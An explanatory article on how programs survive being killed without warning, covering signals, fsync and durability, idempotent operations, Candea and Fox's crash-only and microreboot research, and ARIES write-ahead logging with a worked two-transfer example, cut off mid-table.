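# Crash-only software, idempotent operations and checkpointing for processes that can be killed at any moment

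## What does a program leave behind when it is killed without warning?

A process is a running instance of a program. Its working data is held in memory and lost when the process ends, so a program that needs to keep data for longer writes it to a disk or sends it to another machine. Killing the process without warning can interrupt this work at any point. A file may be left with half a record, or a payment service may have received an order from a program that is no longer running when the reply arrives.

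Engineers have several ways of limiting the damage. Databases record each change before they make it. Services attach identifiers to requests so that a repeated request does no harm, and long computations save copies of their state as they go. Designers of crash-only software go further and build programs that can stop only by crashing. All of these methods work on durable state, meaning data that survives the death of the process or the machine. The program also has to do this work before it is killed, because none of its own code runs at that moment.

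### Asking a process to stop, and ending it

Linux stops a process with signals, which are numbered notices delivered by the kernel (the core of the operating system). According to the Linux manual's *signal(7)* page, a program may ignore the signal SIGTERM or catch it with a handler, a function that runs when the signal arrives. Sending SIGTERM is therefore a graceful stop, a request that the process finish or tidy up and then exit by itself. No program can catch, block or ignore SIGKILL, which is a hard kill. A hard kill ends a process from outside, at once, without running any more of its code. Cutting the power or switching off a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others) is also a hard kill.

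Many programs are less prepared to stop gracefully than their programmers suppose. If a program has no handler for SIGTERM, the default action terminates it. Programmers often put cleanup code in functions that run at exit, but according to the Linux manual's *atexit(3)* page, those functions do not run when a signal ends the process. Python also skips its exit functions when a signal it does not handle ends the process (Montanaro, *atexit*). A program with exit functions but no SIGTERM handler therefore stops as abruptly on SIGTERM as on SIGKILL.

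Large systems usually give a program a chance to shut down before killing it. Kubernetes runs programs in containers (isolated packages) spread over many machines, and groups related containers into a pod. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, when someone deletes a pod, the system first runs any shutdown hook that the owner has defined, then sends SIGTERM to the main process of each container, in no fixed order. The hook and the processes share a grace period of 30 seconds by default. If the hook is still running when that period ends, Kubernetes extends it once by 2 seconds. It then sends SIGKILL to any processes that remain.

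Cloud companies also sell spare capacity cheaply on the condition that they may take it back at any time, with little notice and no guarantee of any. Google's discount reaches 91 percent. According to *Spot Instance interruption notices*, AWS gives two minutes' notice on a best-effort basis and recommends checking for it every five seconds. Google Cloud's *Spot VMs* describes a default of no separate notice before the shutdown signal, after which the machine has up to 30 seconds before Google forces it off. Microsoft gives up to 30 seconds' notice, and only to customers who have opted in, according to *Use Azure Spot Virtual Machines*.

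| Provider | Warning | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Two minutes, best effort; none in advance if the machine hibernates | Data in outside storage; the machine's local volumes lose theirs when it stops |
| Google Cloud | Up to 30 seconds, best effort; an optional 120-second notice is in preview | Persistent disks of a stopped machine, which the owner can still read |
| Microsoft | Up to 30 seconds, best effort, opt-in | Disks under the default policy; nothing if the owner chose deletion |

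AWS's *Prepare for Spot Instance interruptions* says that an interruption may come before any warning, and advises customers to test for this by terminating a machine themselves. The same advice applies to grace periods in general. Thirty seconds' notice can save a program from repeating some work, but a program that relies on that notice to keep its data correct will eventually have incorrect data.

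### What vanishes and what stays

A process killed without warning loses everything in its own memory, including variables, caches, and buffered output not yet handed to the kernel. Any remaining cleanup code does not run. The record of which step the program had reached and what came next is also lost, unless the programmer arranged to store it outside that memory.

Files remain as the last completed operation left them. That can leave a record truncated, because a single write call may store fewer bytes than the program requested. The program then has to make another call for the rest, as the Linux manual's *write(2)* page explains, and it can be killed between the two calls.

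Work that a program started outside its own process can continue after the program is killed. When a process ends, the kernel closes its open files, and any child processes live on under a new parent, according to the Linux manual's *_exit(3)* page. A script that launched a long file conversion can therefore die while the conversion continues. Messages that have reached another machine can't be recalled, and the receiver will normally act on them. A job that the program started on a remote cluster keeps running and costing money.

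A lock reserves a resource for one user at a time. Whether it outlasts a killed process depends on where it is stored. The kernel releases any lock that it has tied to the process's open files. But if the program took the lock by creating a file with an agreed name, or by recording its own name in a database on another machine, the lock remains, and other programs wait until it expires or somebody removes it.

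### Written, but not yet flushed

Whether the latest data in a file survives depends on what died. antirez (2012), in *Redis persistence demystified*, breaks a simple write to a database into five steps. (antirez is the pen name of the author of Redis, a database that works in memory and copies its data to disk.)

1. The client sends a write command. The data is in the client's memory.
2. The database receives it. The data is in the database's memory.
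3. The database calls the operating system to write it. The data is in the kernel's buffer.
4. The kernel passes it to the disk controller. The data is in the disk's cache.
5. The controller writes it to the physical medium.

After step 3, the data is safe if the database process dies, because the kernel is still running and will finish writing the data. A power cut also erases the kernel's memory, so the data is safe from a power cut only after step 5. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a hard kill of the whole virtual machine acts like a power cut on anything that kernel had not yet passed on.

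According to antirez, Linux typically lets written data wait up to 30 seconds before sending it to the disk, because large transfers are faster than small ones. A program can shorten the wait with the system call fsync, which flushes a file to the disk. The Linux manual's *fsync(2)* page says that the call returns only once the device reports that the transfer is complete, and that the data can then be retrieved even after a system crash. For a newly created file, the program may also need to flush the directory, because the file's name is stored there.

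Ordinary testing does not reveal a missing flush. A program that writes a file and reads it back gets the new data from the kernel's buffer, and that data survives even if the process is killed with SIGKILL. A write can also appear to succeed despite a disk error. According to the Linux manual, some file systems may report the error only at a later write, at the flush or when the program closes the file.

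Programmers skip the flush because it is slow. Redis lets its users choose when to flush. At the strictest setting, it flushes before it confirms a write. At the default, it flushes about once a second, and a power cut can lose up to two seconds of data. At the loosest, it leaves the timing to the kernel, which puts around 30 seconds of confirmed writes at risk. Even then, a client that waits for each reply receives confirmation only after step 3, so killing only the Redis process loses no confirmed writes.

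SQLite, a database that runs inside other programs, has a setting with the same property. In *Process vs OS level durability (sync=NORMAL, WAL)*, example-user (2020) asked why a completed change survived a crash of the application but might be undone after a crash of the operating system. Richard Hipp, SQLite's author, replied that the database had written its record of the change to the file system but had not called fsync.

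### Durable, atomic, consistent, idempotent

A description of data as durable is incomplete unless it specifies whether the data survives the death of the process or of the machine. The other terms describe the condition of the surviving data.

A change is atomic if a kill at any moment leaves either all of it or none of it. Redis saves its periodic snapshots this way. It writes the new snapshot to a temporary file, flushes that file to disk, and then renames it over the old one in an indivisible operation. A kill at any point leaves a complete snapshot on the disk, either the old one or the new one. SQLite provides the same guarantee for a transaction, which is a group of changes that belong together. Its developers test this with a program that simulates system crashes and power failures.

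An atomic transaction is not necessarily durable. In SQLite's default mode, a transaction takes effect when the database deletes a certain file, but avi.im's *sqlite fsync* points out that the default settings do not flush the directory after that deletion. A power cut immediately afterwards can bring the file back and cancel the transaction. The database then contains no half-made change, but it has lost a change it had reported as complete.

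Data is consistent if it obeys the rules its users rely on, such as the rule that moving money between two accounts leaves their sum unchanged. Recovery is the work a program does at start-up to make its durable state consistent again. An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a balance to 400 is idempotent, but subtracting 100 from it is not.

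### Moving 100 between two accounts

Suppose that account A holds 500 and account B holds 200, and a program moves 100 from A to B. It reads A's balance, subtracts 100 and writes the result; then it reads B's balance, adds 100 and writes that. Each write is atomic and reaches the disk at once. The program keeps no log or other record of its progress. For a hard kill at each point, the table shows the balances on disk right after the kill, after a restart that runs the same transfer from the beginning, and if the program never restarts.

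| Moment of the kill | Left on disk | After a restart from the beginning | With no restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first write | A 500, B 200 | A 400, B 300: correct | The accounts are sound, but B never gets the money |
| Between the writes | A 400, B 200 | A 300, B 300: A has paid twice, and 100 is missing | 100 is missing |
| After the second write | A 400, B 300 | A 300, B 400: the transfer has happened twice | Correct |

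The kill between the writes reduces the sum from 700 to 600. Reversing the two writes would not help, because the kill would then leave A with 500 and B with 300, and the bank rather than the customer would be 100 short. A restarted program cannot detect the error from balances of 400 in A and 200 in B, because both are valid. It would need a record that they once added up to 700, or that a transfer was under way.

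The repeated transfer in the bottom row is harder to detect. The data is wrong, but the sum is still 700, so an auditor who checks only totals finds nothing.

Even in the top row, a restart completes the transfer only if the order is in durable state, for example in a queue on another machine. If the order existed only in the killed process's memory, the restarted program has nothing to do. In all three cases the customer has received no confirmation, so they cannot tell which one has occurred.

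Idempotent writes would repair all three rows if the program had stored the instruction "set A to 400 and B to 300" before touching either account. After a restart, it could carry out the instruction again from any of these states and arrive at the right balances, provided nobody else had changed them in the meantime. The unprotected program also computes 400 and 300, but keeps them only in memory, so after a restart it computes new figures from whatever balances it finds. Database logs store the intended changes so that they survive the kill.

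A power cut is worse than SIGKILL if the program does not flush its writes. Both writes may still be in the kernel's buffer when the power fails, and antirez notes that a disk controller may reorder writes for speed. If the two balances are stored in different places on the disk, a power cut several seconds after the second write can leave any of the four combinations of old and new balances. In one of them, A is 500 and B is 300 because only the second write reached the disk, which could not happen here with SIGKILL.

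### Killed and restarted, or killed for good

As the last two columns of the table show, a kill after the second write is harmful only if somebody restarts the program. The opposite can happen in software with a sound recovery procedure. After a kill between the writes, the 100 stays missing until the program restarts, but the restart prevents lasting harm. Showing that a kill is harmless when nothing follows is therefore no evidence that it is harmless when recovery follows, or the reverse.

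They also require different preparations. A program that will restart needs enough durable state to recover from, and recovery code that interprets that state correctly. If the program will never run again, recovery code is useless, so whatever the kill left behind, including locks, child processes and remote jobs, must be acceptable as it is, or someone else must clean it up.

A program rarely determines whether it will be restarted automatically. In Kubernetes, that depends on the pod's restart policy. Under some policies, the system restarts a failed container repeatedly, after delays that begin at 10 seconds and double up to five minutes. Under the policy "Never", it normally leaves the container dead. AWS automatically replaces a lost machine if it belongs to an Auto Scaling group, and Google's managed groups keep trying to recreate a lost machine until capacity returns. If Microsoft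 evicts a machine because the price rose above the customer's limit, the owner has to restart it, even if the price falls again.

A process may still be running after the system has removed it from its records. When an operator force-deletes a pod, Kubernetes erases the pod's entry without waiting for the machine that was running it to confirm that it has stopped, so that a new pod can take the same name immediately. For a short time, the old program and its replacement may both be running and writing to the same accounts.

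## Why build software that can only be stopped by crashing it?

Any program that runs long enough will die without warning. A program that keeps data therefore needs recovery code, even if it can also stop gracefully. In *Crash-Only Software* (2003), Candea and Fox argued that such a program needs no way to stop other than crashing. They summarized the design as "stop = crash" and "start = recover", meaning that an operator stops the program by killing it, and the program runs its recovery code every time it starts.

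### The case against a clean shutdown

Nobody can build a large system that never crashes, and Candea and Fox say this applies to telephone switches and mainframes too. Software must therefore be at least as well prepared for a crash as for a clean shutdown. Once it is, the shutdown procedure duplicates work the recovery code can already do, and the extra code adds bugs.

Programmers often keep a clean shutdown procedure because it lets a program run faster. Many Unix file systems, for example, buffer metadata changes in memory and write them to disk during a clean shutdown. After a crash, the next startup begins with a long disk check, which cannot always repair the damage. Candea and Fox accept this tradeoff for a system that has to be fast, but reject it for one that has to be always available.

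A clean shutdown also takes time, as their comparison of three systems shows.

| System | Clean reboot | Crash reboot |
|---|---|---|
| RedHat 8 (Linux) | 104 seconds | 75 seconds |
| JBoss 3.0 (a server that runs Java applications) | 47 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Windows XP | 61 seconds | 48 seconds |

The crash reboots were 17 to 28 percent shorter, and no important data was lost. Candea and Fox call the comparison casual and don't say how many trials they ran. The Linux machine also had a file system that logs its changes, so it didn't need the long disk check after a crash. A clean shutdown can thus take more time than it saves, but a program that recovers slowly could easily give the opposite result.

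In a crash-only system, the switch that turns a component off is outside the component and runs none of its code, as with any hard kill. A component that is stuck in a loop or has corrupted its own memory may be unable to run a shutdown procedure, but the switch still works. Using the switch is also idempotent, so an operator who is unsure whether a component is dead can kill it again.

Most programs rarely run their recovery code, and the situations that trigger it are hard to reproduce, so it tends to contain undiscovered bugs. A crash-only program runs its recovery code at every start. Candea and Fox expect this to make the code more reliable, but they did not measure the effect. The benefit is limited because restarting after a kill while the program is idle exercises less of the recovery code than restarting after a kill halfway through an update.

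Programmers also have to plan for fewer kinds of failure. A monitoring program that detects a hang, a slowdown or an unexplained error can kill the component, which then recovers as it would from any other crash.

### Why a restart cures so many faults

Restarting a faulty program is useful only if the fault does not recur immediately. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), Jim Gray of Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, analysed the failures of a commercial fault-tolerant system and found that administration and software were the major causes. He pointed out that faults in production software are often transient. Testing tends to catch the bugs that appear every time and miss those that need an unlucky coincidence, such as two threads changing the same data at the same moment. Engineers call these Heisenbugs. They usually do not reappear when the program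 runs again, because the timing is different.

According to All Things Distributed's *Back-to-Basics Weekend Reading* (2017), Gray's report was for a very long time the only available study of reliability in production systems. His remedy combined transactions with process pairs, in which a second process is ready to take over from the first. He also wanted each process to be "fail-fast", meaning that it should either work correctly or detect the fault, signal it and stop (passage reproduced in *Background on "fail fast"*, 2024). Crash-only design adds an outside party that can stop the process when it fails to detect its own fault.

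Restarts can also prevent failures. A program that runs for weeks may slowly use up memory or accumulate small errors in its data. Restarting it before these cause a failure is called software rejuvenation. Candea (2005), in *Crash-Only Software and Microreboot*, describes a bug in the Patriot missile defence system during the Gulf War that operators could avoid only by rebooting every eight hours. Neither a fix nor that advice reached the field in time, and the system failed to intercept a missile that hit a US Army barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The search company Inktomi rebooted the machines in its cluster several times a day, a few at a time. Some programmers at large Internet portals never wrote code to release memory, because they knew that somebody would soon kill the process.

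Engineers at Ericsson had built restarts into Erlang, a programming language they designed in the 1980s for telephone switches. Erlang divides a program into many small processes that share no memory. When a process meets an unexpected error, it dies, and another process, its supervisor, starts a new one. Erlang programmers call this "letting it crash". If a supervisor has to restart processes too often within a set period, it ends its remaining processes and then itself, and the supervisor above it takes over.

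### What a crash-only system requires

A restart clears a component's memory, so any data worth keeping must be stored elsewhere. Candea and Fox require all important lasting data to be kept in dedicated state stores, such as databases, file servers or special stores for shopping carts. The application then contains only program logic and has little to recover. This also lets specialists write the difficult code in a few widely used databases, instead of leaving it to many applications of uneven quality.

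The stores themselves must also be crash-only, or the problem just moves to them. Most commercial databases of 2003 survived a crash without losing data but recovered too slowly to qualify. Candea and Fox cite the original Postgres design of the 1980s as a store that did qualify. It never overwrote old data, so after a crash it only had to mark the unfinished transactions as aborted. This made recovery almost immediate, though normal operation was somewhat slower. They also warn against stores that are too powerful or too weak for their purpose. Session data, such as the contents of a shopping cart, usually has one reader and one writer and lasts only minutes, so it does not need a full transactional database.

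Several further requirements allow the rest of the system to carry on while one component is down:

- **Enforced boundaries.** Something outside the components, such as the operating system or a virtual machine, keeps them apart, so that killing one cannot damage the memory of another.
- **Timeouts on every call.** A component that gets no answer in time assumes that the other has failed and reports it to a recovery agent, which can kill and restart it. The kill makes the assumption true even if the other component was only slow.
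- **Leased resources.** A lease is a right that lapses unless the holder renews it. With leases, a killed component cannot hold memory, processor time or stored data for ever. A free email service might renew a six-month lease on a user's data at each login, for example, and delete the data when the lease runs out.
- **Self-describing requests.** Each request carries all the context that a component needs to process it, so a fresh copy of the component can take it over. It also carries a time-to-live, after which nobody should retry it, and a mark showing whether it is idempotent.

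Candea and Fox consider these properties sufficient for a crash-only system, though some systems may not need all of them. In 2003 they knew of many Internet systems with some of the properties, but none with all of them.

### One failed request

Their main example is a customer who asks to see a shopping cart just as the data store that holds it fails. Under what they call the restart/retry architecture, the request proceeds as follows.

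1. The web server receives the request and attaches a time-to-live. It marks the request as idempotent, because looking at a cart changes nothing.
2. The application server splits the request into parts. One of them goes to the component that reads the cart from the session store.
3. The store does not answer before the timeout, and the component reports it to the recovery agent.
4. The agent kills the store, in case it is still half alive, and starts it again.
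5. Any component that calls the store during its recovery receives an error called RetryAfter, with an estimate in milliseconds of how long recovery will take.
6. When that time has passed, the component checks that the request is idempotent and still within its time-to-live, and sends it again. The recovered store returns the cart, and the customer has noticed only a delay.

If the time-to-live runs out first, the error travels back up the chain until a component retries the request or the customer gets a failure message. The web server can also send the estimate to the browser in HTTP's Retry-After header.

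An order for goods needs more care because repeating it might buy them twice. Candea and Fox offer three choices for requests that are not idempotent: roll the operation back, compensate for it with a new action, or tolerate the inconsistency that a retry leaves. They also vary the estimates given to different callers and limit the number of attempts, so that a flood of retries doesn't bring the store down again.

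### A satellite ground station

The Stanford group first applied partial restarts to Mercury, a ground station that communicated with two of the university's satellites. Its software consisted of separate Java processes that exchanged messages. Operators had long fixed most failures by restarting the software, and the researchers wanted to automate the restarts and make them faster.

Candea, Cutler and Fox (2004), in *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots*, explain why they worked on recovery time rather than on making failures rarer. Availability, the share of time for which a system works, is

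availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR the mean time to recover. If failures are rare compared with the time it takes to recover, the share of time lost is close to MTTR / MTTF. Cutting recovery time to a tenth therefore helps as much as making failures ten times rarer. Recovery time is also easier to check, because an engineer can cause a failure and time the recovery, while rare failures take years to count.

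In *Reducing Recovery Time in a Small Recursively Restartable System* (2002), Candea, Cutler and colleagues killed each component with SIGKILL 100 times and measured the time from the signal until the component was ready for work again. At first, any failure required restarting the whole station, which took 24.75 seconds. They then arranged for each component to restart alone.

| Component killed | Typical time between failures | Recovery when only this component restarts |
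|---|---|---|
| Message bus | 1 month | 5.73 seconds |
| Radio tuner | 5 hours | 5.59 seconds |
| Satellite position estimator | 5 hours | 9.50 seconds |
| Antenna tracker | 5 hours | 9.76 seconds |
| Radio link | 10 minutes | 20.93 seconds |

The radio link, the component that failed most often, was also the slowest to recover. It combined a stable part, which took a long time to negotiate with the hardware at start-up, and an unstable part, which translated commands. After the researchers separated them, the command translator could recover in 5.76 seconds without disturbing the other part. With a failure every ten minutes, the formula gives about 4 percent downtime if the whole station restarts, and about 1 percent if only the command translator does.

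Some components had to restart together. The position estimator and the antenna tracker synchronised at start-up, so restarting one caused the other to fail soon after. Restarting both at once cut recovery time to just over six seconds. The researchers also tested a recovery program that misjudged 30 percent of the cases in which both halves of the radio link needed a restart. Its mistakes raised the average recovery time from 21.24 to 29.19 seconds. Always restarting the two halves together in such cases reduced it to 21.63 seconds.

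Seconds matter for a ground station because a satellite is overhead for only about 15 minutes at a time. If the antenna loses the satellite for too long, the link breaks and the rest of the session is lost. But Mercury was easier to restart safely than software for a shop or a bank, because its components kept no lasting data of their own and only read stored data during a pass, so killing them could not damage that data.

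### An online auction

The group's next test did involve durable data. In *Microreboot* (2004), Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues used an auction site modelled on eBay, with accounts, 132,000 items and 1.5 million bids in a MySQL database. The site ran on a JBoss server that the researchers had modified to microreboot, which means restarting one component of a running application and leaving the rest alone. If a microreboot interrupted a transaction, the server aborted the transaction and the database rolled it back.

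The researchers injected 26 kinds of fault, including deadlocks, endless loops, memory leaks and corrupted data. A recovery program tried the least disruptive remedy first. It restarted individual components and, if the failure persisted, moved on to the web interface, the whole application, the Java process that contained the server, and finally the operating system. If nothing helped, or if the same failures kept returning, it called a human.

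For 19 of the 26 kinds of fault, restarting small components was enough, or the fault disappeared without a restart. Four of those 19 still left wrong data in the database that somebody had to repair by hand. The other seven included damaged database tables, leaks outside the application and flipped bits in memory, most of which needed a larger restart or manual repair. The researchers found no published survey of faults in such systems and chose theirs on advice from people in industry, so 19 in 26 is weak evidence of how often a microreboot would work in practice.

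The measurements of speed are firmer. The table gives averages over ten trials for each component, with 500 simulated customers using the site.

| What restarted | Recovery time |
|---|---|
| One component | 0.4 to 0.6 seconds |
| The largest group of components that must restart together | 0.8 seconds |
| The web interface | 1.0 second |
| The whole auction application | 7.7 seconds |
| The Java process, including the server | 19.1 seconds |

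Almost all of this time went into starting up. Killing the Java process took practically no time, but the server then had to start more than 70 services of its own before it could load the application.

The researchers injected three faults at ten-minute intervals and counted the failed requests. When the recovery program restarted the whole Java process each time, 11,752 requests failed. With microreboots, 233 failed, 98 percent fewer. One reason is that the rest of the site kept working during a microreboot. Another is that the Java process held session data in its own memory, so a full restart logged customers out and their later requests failed too. The researchers had also built a version that kept sessions on separate machines, where they would have survived a full restart, so the 98 percent reduction is partly due to where session data was stored in this test.

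Some customers never noticed a microreboot. When the server answered idempotent requests with a Retry-After message, about half of the remaining failures disappeared. Most of the other failures were requests that a component was already processing when the microreboot began. Waiting a fifth of a second before the restart let many of them finish. For one type of search, retries cut failures from 31 to 15, and adding the wait cut them to zero. The wait is a small graceful stop, and it helps only if the faulty component can still finish some of its work.

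The researchers also tested rejuvenation by giving two components a memory leak. When memory ran low, a monitoring service restarted components one at a time, starting with those that had released the most memory in earlier restarts. Over 30 minutes, 1,383 requests failed, compared with 11,915 when the service restarted the whole process. Candea later reported a smaller, fourfold improvement in a version of the experiment with 350 customers.

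### Restarting on mere suspicion

A monitoring program that reacts quickly will sometimes report a healthy component as failed, while one that waits for more evidence leaves customers with a faulty service for longer. Operators have good reason to wait for certainty when a restart is slow or disruptive, but if it is quick and causes little disruption, they can restart the component first and investigate afterwards.

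In the auction experiment, a full restart caused an average of 3,917 requests to fail, and a microreboot caused 78 to fail. Suppose a monitor raises 49 false alarms for every real failure, and each alarm triggers a microreboot. The 50 microreboots would cause 3,900 failed requests, slightly fewer than a single full restart triggered by a monitor that makes no mistakes. On this basis, Candea and colleagues claimed that their system could tolerate a false alarm rate of 98 percent. The averages come from only three faults, and the calculation assumes that the monitor detects a real failure immediately.

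Waiting also causes requests to fail. With a fault in the most heavily used component, 102 requests failed in the first second, more than the 78 lost to a microreboot. Let p be the probability that a suspected component is faulty, and suppose that one more second would show whether it is. Waiting then loses an expected 102p requests, while restarting at once needlessly loses an expected 78(1 − p). An immediate microreboot is better when p is above 43 percent. For a full restart, which loses 3,917 requests, p would have to be above 97 percent.

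All of this works only if a component can be killed at any moment without damaging anything. Otherwise, restarting a healthy component can do more harm than losing a few dozen requests. In a program like the bank transfer without a log, a restart triggered by a false alarm between the two writes would lose the money.

### Costs and limits

Candea and Fox expected crash-only systems to handle fewer requests per second, but thought the gain in availability justified this. They compared this to early high-level programming languages, whose programs ran more slowly than hand-written machine code until compilers improved. In the later auction experiment, throughput stayed within 2 percent across all the versions tested, but the average response time rose from about 15 to 28 milliseconds when session data moved to separate machines. A person cannot perceive that difference, but it could add up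 in a service that makes many such calls in a row. The researchers did not compare their auction site with the program they had built it from, because the two worked differently, so the performance lost by converting an application remains unmeasured.

The restart/retry architecture also needs most requests to be idempotent. Candea and Fox say that many operations in an Internet service already are, and that programmers can often make the others idempotent with sequence numbers or transactions. They concede that this may not suit every application. Their own test was an easy case, because only 10 percent of the simulated customers' requests changed the database.

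Crash-only design is a poor fit for long tasks. Killing a component that answers requests in milliseconds loses very little, but killing a computation in its tenth hour may lose all the work it has done. Candea and Fox limited their proposal to short tasks for this reason. Candea later suggested saving a checkpoint, a copy of the component's state from which it can continue. He also warned that if the state was already corrupt when the program saved it, restarting from the checkpoint brings the corruption back.

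Training neural networks is a current example. *DaiFu* (2025), a paper on crash recovery for deep learning, describes existing practice as either restarting a crashed program from scratch or returning to a checkpoint. It argues that a full restart is too heavy a response to a small programming error or a temporary fault. It proposes intercepting the crash and repairing the program while it is still in memory, which is close to the opposite of crash-only design.

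Restarting a program does not correct wrong data it has already stored. Candea and Fox say that their proposal does not cover data errors, and refer readers to other methods, such as running three copies of a component and comparing their results. This can expose an error in one copy, but copies that share a bug will produce the same wrong answer. In the auction experiment, restarting the whole process was no better than a microreboot when somebody had to repair the data by hand.

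A restart doesn't fix bugs that appear every time. Candea warns developers not to relax their testing on the assumption that restarts will deal with the consequences. With less testing, more of the bugs in the finished program would be permanent, and restarts would cure fewer failures.

A microreboot can also leave data locked when a full restart would release it. The researchers built a component that opened its own database connection without going through the server, locked some data, and shared the connection with a second component. After a microreboot of the first component, the second still held the connection open, so the data stayed locked until the database session timed out. If the whole process had died, the operating system would have closed the connection and the database would have released the lock at once.

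Converting existing software is difficult for similar reasons. Older programs often mix their data handling with everything else, and Candea calls this the most important limitation for existing systems. He also doubts that the design is feasible for some software, such as real-time control loops whose parts depend closely on each other.

### What has become standard practice

Much of the design is ordinary engineering in 2025 and 2026. Kubernetes can restart containers that have failed, and it can also check running containers at intervals and restart any that repeatedly fail to respond. Many web applications keep their lasting data in separate databases, so operators can replace any copy of the application. *Building Extensible Program Logics through Effect Handlers* (2026), a paper on proving programs correct, says that systems with durable data typically run a recovery procedure when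 they restart. In its mathematical model, a crash discards the rest of the running computation and calls the main program again, much as Candea and Fox's two equations require.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the Stanford work. The project's own summary, *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*, reports that engineers and researchers at Amazon, Oracle, eBay, Microsoft and Google told the group that its work had strongly influenced them. It names one company, Aster Data Systems, that designed its database as crash-only from the start.

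Software that can only be stopped by crashing it is much less common. Kubernetes and the large cloud companies normally try to warn a program before they kill it, so software for these platforms usually has two ways to stop, gracefully or by crashing, and its programmers have to make both work. A graceful stop lets a server finish the requests it has already accepted, which also proved worthwhile in the auction experiment. But a web application that keeps its data in a database can stop abruptly only because the database is designed to stop safely, and the database itself can be killed in the middle of a write.

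## How does a database survive being killed in the middle of a write?

Most databases survive a kill by keeping a log, an append-only file. Before a database overwrites stored data, it writes a record of the change to the log and flushes the record to disk. When it restarts, it compares the log with the data, makes any missing changes and reverses any changes from unfinished transactions.

The best-known method for doing this is ARIES, which Mohan, Haderle and colleagues (1992) developed at IBM. It is still in use. For example, *BtrLog* (Kuschewski, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a logging service for cloud databases designed around ARIES's requirements.

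### The write-ahead rule

A database keeps its data in pages, fixed-size blocks that usually hold many rows each. To change a row, it copies the page from disk into a buffer in memory and changes the copy. The page on disk is out of date until the database writes the new version back. A kill erases the buffer, so recovery has to work from the pages on disk and the log.

A typical log record describes one change. It contains redo information, for making the change again, and undo information, for reversing it. A transaction commits when the database guarantees that its changes are permanent. Haerder and Reuter (1983), in *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery*, give two rules for writing the log:

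- The undo information for a change must be in the log on disk before the changed page overwrites the old one. This is the write-ahead rule.
- The redo information for all of a transaction's changes must be in the log on disk before the database reports that the transaction has committed.

These rules are sufficient because a kill can leave any single change in only four conditions.

| Had the transaction committed? | Is the change in the page on disk? | What recovery must do | Why it can |
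|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing | |
| Yes | No | Make the change again | The redo information reached the disk before the commit |
| No | Yes | Reverse the change | The undo information reached the disk before the page |
| No | No | Nothing | The log record may be missing, but nobody needs it |

The same reasoning applies if the database is killed while writing to the log. If the last record is incomplete, the change it describes can't have reached the data on disk, and its transaction can't have committed. Recovery can ignore the record if the database can tell it is incomplete, for example from a checksum. Kuschewski and colleagues note that any database that logs to ordinary files must guard against such torn writes and have a way to find the last good record. Damage in the middle of the log is more serious. According to *Design and Reliability of a User Space Write-Ahead Log in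 Rust* (2025), a change to one record can make recovery impossible.

A power cut can also tear a data page, leaving half of the new version and half of the old. A log record such as "add 100 to B" cannot repair that, because the torn page no longer holds a reliable value for B. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, therefore puts a copy of the whole page in the log the first time the page changes after a checkpoint.

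### Why pages reach the disk too early or too late

A database would need no undo if it kept every changed page in memory until the transaction committed. It would need no redo if it wrote all the changed pages to disk at each commit. A database that may write uncommitted changes to disk follows a "steal" policy, and one that writes all of a transaction's changed pages to disk at commit follows a "force" policy, to use the common terms introduced by Haerder and Reuter.

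| | Writes changed pages at commit (force) | Writes them later (no-force) |
|---|---|---|
| **May write uncommitted changes (steal)** | Needs undo | Needs undo and redo |
| **Holds them back (no-steal)** | Needs neither, if it can write all the pages in one indivisible step | Needs redo |

Holding pages back takes a lot of memory, because the buffer must have room for everything the longest transaction changes. Mohan and colleagues add that some pages might never reach the disk. If many transactions are changing different rows on the same page, the page may contain an uncommitted change at all times.

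Writing pages at commit is slow. A bank may have a page of branch totals that almost every transaction changes, and under a force policy the database would write this page to disk thousands of times. It is faster to add a short record to the end of the log and write the page later. The lecture notes *Page-Model Crash Recovery Algorithms* also recommend flushing the records of several transactions together, because the flush at commit can become a bottleneck.

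ARIES supports steal and no-force together, so the database can write pages whenever it is convenient but needs both undo and redo after a kill.

Every commit still has to wait for the log flush, and in the cloud that flush often has to cross a network, because a machine's own disks may disappear along with the machine. Kuschewski and colleagues' service sends each log record to several machines at once. With three machines, a record counts as durable once two have flushed it to their own disks, so losing one machine loses no committed data. In their tests, adding a record took as little as a quarter of the time it took on a high-end Amazon network disk.

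### What ARIES keeps track of

ARIES gives every log record a log sequence number (LSN), which is higher than that of any earlier record. When the database changes a page, it stores the number of the log record for that change on the page. This stored number, called the page-LSN, shows which changes the page already contains. If the page-LSN is 5, the page includes the change in record 5 and any earlier changes to that page, but no later ones.

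Each record also contains the number of the previous record from the same transaction, so the database can follow a transaction backwards. While it runs, the database keeps two tables in memory. The transaction table lists each active transaction and its latest log record. The dirty-page table lists pages whose latest changes may not have reached the disk and, for each page, the number of the earliest log record whose change might be missing from the disk.

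A kill erases both tables, so the database regularly copies them into the log in what is called a log checkpoint. The database writes a record to mark the beginning, then collects the tables' contents and writes them in a second record that marks the end. It then stores the first record's position in the master record, which is at a fixed place on disk. If a kill interrupts the checkpoint, the master record still points to the previous one.

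ARIES doesn't stop transactions during a checkpoint or write any data pages for it. Other records may therefore appear in the log between the checkpoint's beginning and end, and its tables may be slightly out of date by the time they reach the disk, which is why the checkpoint is called "fuzzy". Recovery corrects the tables by reading the log from the beginning of the checkpoint onwards.

### Two transfers and a kill

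Suppose that accounts A, B and C hold 500, 200 and 300, and are on pages 1, 2 and 3. Transaction T1 moves 100 from A to B, as in the earlier example. Transaction T2 moves 50 from C to B, but has not committed when the kill comes. The log contains these records:

| Number | Transaction | Record | Previous record of the transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T1 | Subtract 100 from A (page 1) | None |
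| 2 | T2 | Subtract 50 from C (page 3) | None |
| 3 | | Checkpoint begins | |
| 4 | | Checkpoint ends. T1 and T2 are active; page 1 is dirty from record 1, page 3 from record 2 | |
| 5 | T1 | Add 100 to B (page 2) | 1 |
| 6 | T1 | Commit | 5 |
| 7 | T2 | Add 50 to B (page 2) | 2 |

T2 had to wait for record 6 before it could change B, because T1 held a lock on that row. All seven records have reached the disk. The database wrote page 3 to disk after the checkpoint and page 2 just after record 5, but it has not yet written page 1.

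| Page | In memory before the kill | On disk after the kill | Page number on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
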